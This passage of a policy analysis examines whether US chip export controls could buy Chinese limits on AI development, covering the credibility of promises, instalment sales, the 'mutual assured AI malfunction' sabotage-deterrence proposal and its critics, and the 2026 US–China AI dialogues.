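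A country that paused AI development would find it harder to regain its position, because its rival would have kept adding computing power. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist that both sides observe the same limits.

Iran's reward also included oil revenue, which could help pay for centrifuges but couldn't itself enrich uranium, whereas advanced AI chips would directly increase China's ability to break the limits it had accepted. Belfield's inspections are meant to deal with this problem, but they would have to work from the first delivery of chips. China was a party to the Iranian deal and saw it fail, so it will know that a US president's signature guarantees little.

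### Can Washington make a promise that lasts?

Miller argues in the CNAS commentary that even harsh sanctions lose their force when governments doubt that compliance will bring relief. The decision rule represents this assurance of relief as q, and much of the Chinese commentary suggests that q is low for chips. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls, even as the two governments prepared to discuss AI.

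Miller suggests consulting Congress more closely, delivering relief promptly, and not making relief depend on settling unrelated disputes. He proposes giving Congress a chance to vote against an agreement, as it had with the Iranian deal. But majorities in both houses opposed that deal and could not block it, and the next president abandoned it. A vote would reassure Beijing only if members of both parties supported the agreement.

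Writing the chip controls into law would make the American threat more durable, but it could weaken the promise to lift them, since a president would then need Congress to act. Congress could avoid this by specifying in the same law what China must do and which controls would end once inspectors confirmed it. None of the bills described in the last section is built around such a bargain.

Prompt delivery is easier to arrange. Critics object that Washington can't recall chips once it has sold them, so China could take them and then break the agreement. Washington could limit its loss by selling the chips in instalments. If it released 50,000 every three months and China broke the agreement after a year, China would keep 200,000 chips but get no more, and those it had would soon be out of date. Instalments would also reassure Beijing, which could keep the chips it had received and would need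 to trust Washington only for the next batch. Built-in switches that let Washington disable the chips would remove this reassurance.

Instalments would not work as well for chipmaking tools, which a factory can use for years. That makes tools the riskiest reward for Washington to give, though Beijing would probably value them more than chips because it wants to make chips itself.

Washington is not offering enough chips or good enough ones to change Beijing's mind either. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. Even if such an offer were completely reliable, China would gain little from it in return for limiting its AI programme.

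Washington has not been reliable. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls its recent approach "erratic". Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that, after the November rule on remote access, China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said different American agencies had "different practices". If Beijing thinks one department can undo what another has promised, it will put less trust in even Trump's personal assurance to Xi.

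### Would Washington accept limits too?

American officials usually describe export controls as a way to limit China, but a mutual agreement would also restrict American companies. In his September essay, Amodei suggested that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over China, and called for keeping that lead "as large as possible". Sullivan announced a similar aim in 2022. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Without one, Beijing can't know what it would have to do to satisfy them.

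The United States has already dropped one rule of the kind a treaty would need. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His administration remains hostile to international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in September 2026 that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

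Prominent Chinese experts don't want to slow down either. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he was willing to restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These ideas overlap enough that they could support a narrower bargain than a cap on all large training runs. But it would be harder to verify, because inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing as well as how many there were.

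### Would the threat of sabotage work better?

If no trade is possible, a government could try to deter its rival with a threat other than the loss of chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage already deters rivals. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

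Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. It starts from the fear that one state will try to use AI to dominate all the others. Everyone is in danger if that state loses control of its system, and its rivals may be at its mercy if it doesn't. Those rivals would therefore rather disrupt the project than let it finish, first through covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Since each state can foresee this, none should make the attempt.

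In this strategy, export controls are mainly meant to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. These groups can't build their own chip industry, so controls are more likely to work against them than against China. Governments would track shipments and use location features on the chips to catch smugglers. The strategy also doesn't require China to trust a promise about chip sales, though China would still have to believe that restraint would protect its own projects from sabotage.

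Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied in 2025 that the nuclear analogy is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sabotage has to happen while the rival is still building, so it is closer to preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. A threat to bomb data centres in a country that can now retaliate with nuclear weapons would be harder to believe.

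Covert sabotage would be less dangerous, but it might not achieve enough. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later expanded its enrichment. An AI company could likewise repair its systems and restart training from a saved copy of the model.

Another problem, raised by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, is that governments may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Counting the chips in a data centre does little to reveal a breakthrough in methods, so a government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues want clear escalation steps and more transparency about data centres, which would help. But if the two governments could agree on that much inspection, they would also have much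 of what they need to verify a negotiated limit.

Export controls on China could make this kind of deterrence less stable. If they widened the American lead, Washington would be better placed to attempt dominance, and Beijing would have more reason to sabotage American projects before Washington succeeded.

### Have the US–China talks covered chips?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, but no public account of the talks shows them bargaining over chips. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US trade representative said chip export controls had not come up at that summit (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

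American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November but did not define what counts as an incident.

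On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and the Chinese summary called for cooperation on AI safety and human control but left out chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent described an understanding on military AI, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

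Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. By December the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the two countries should first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.
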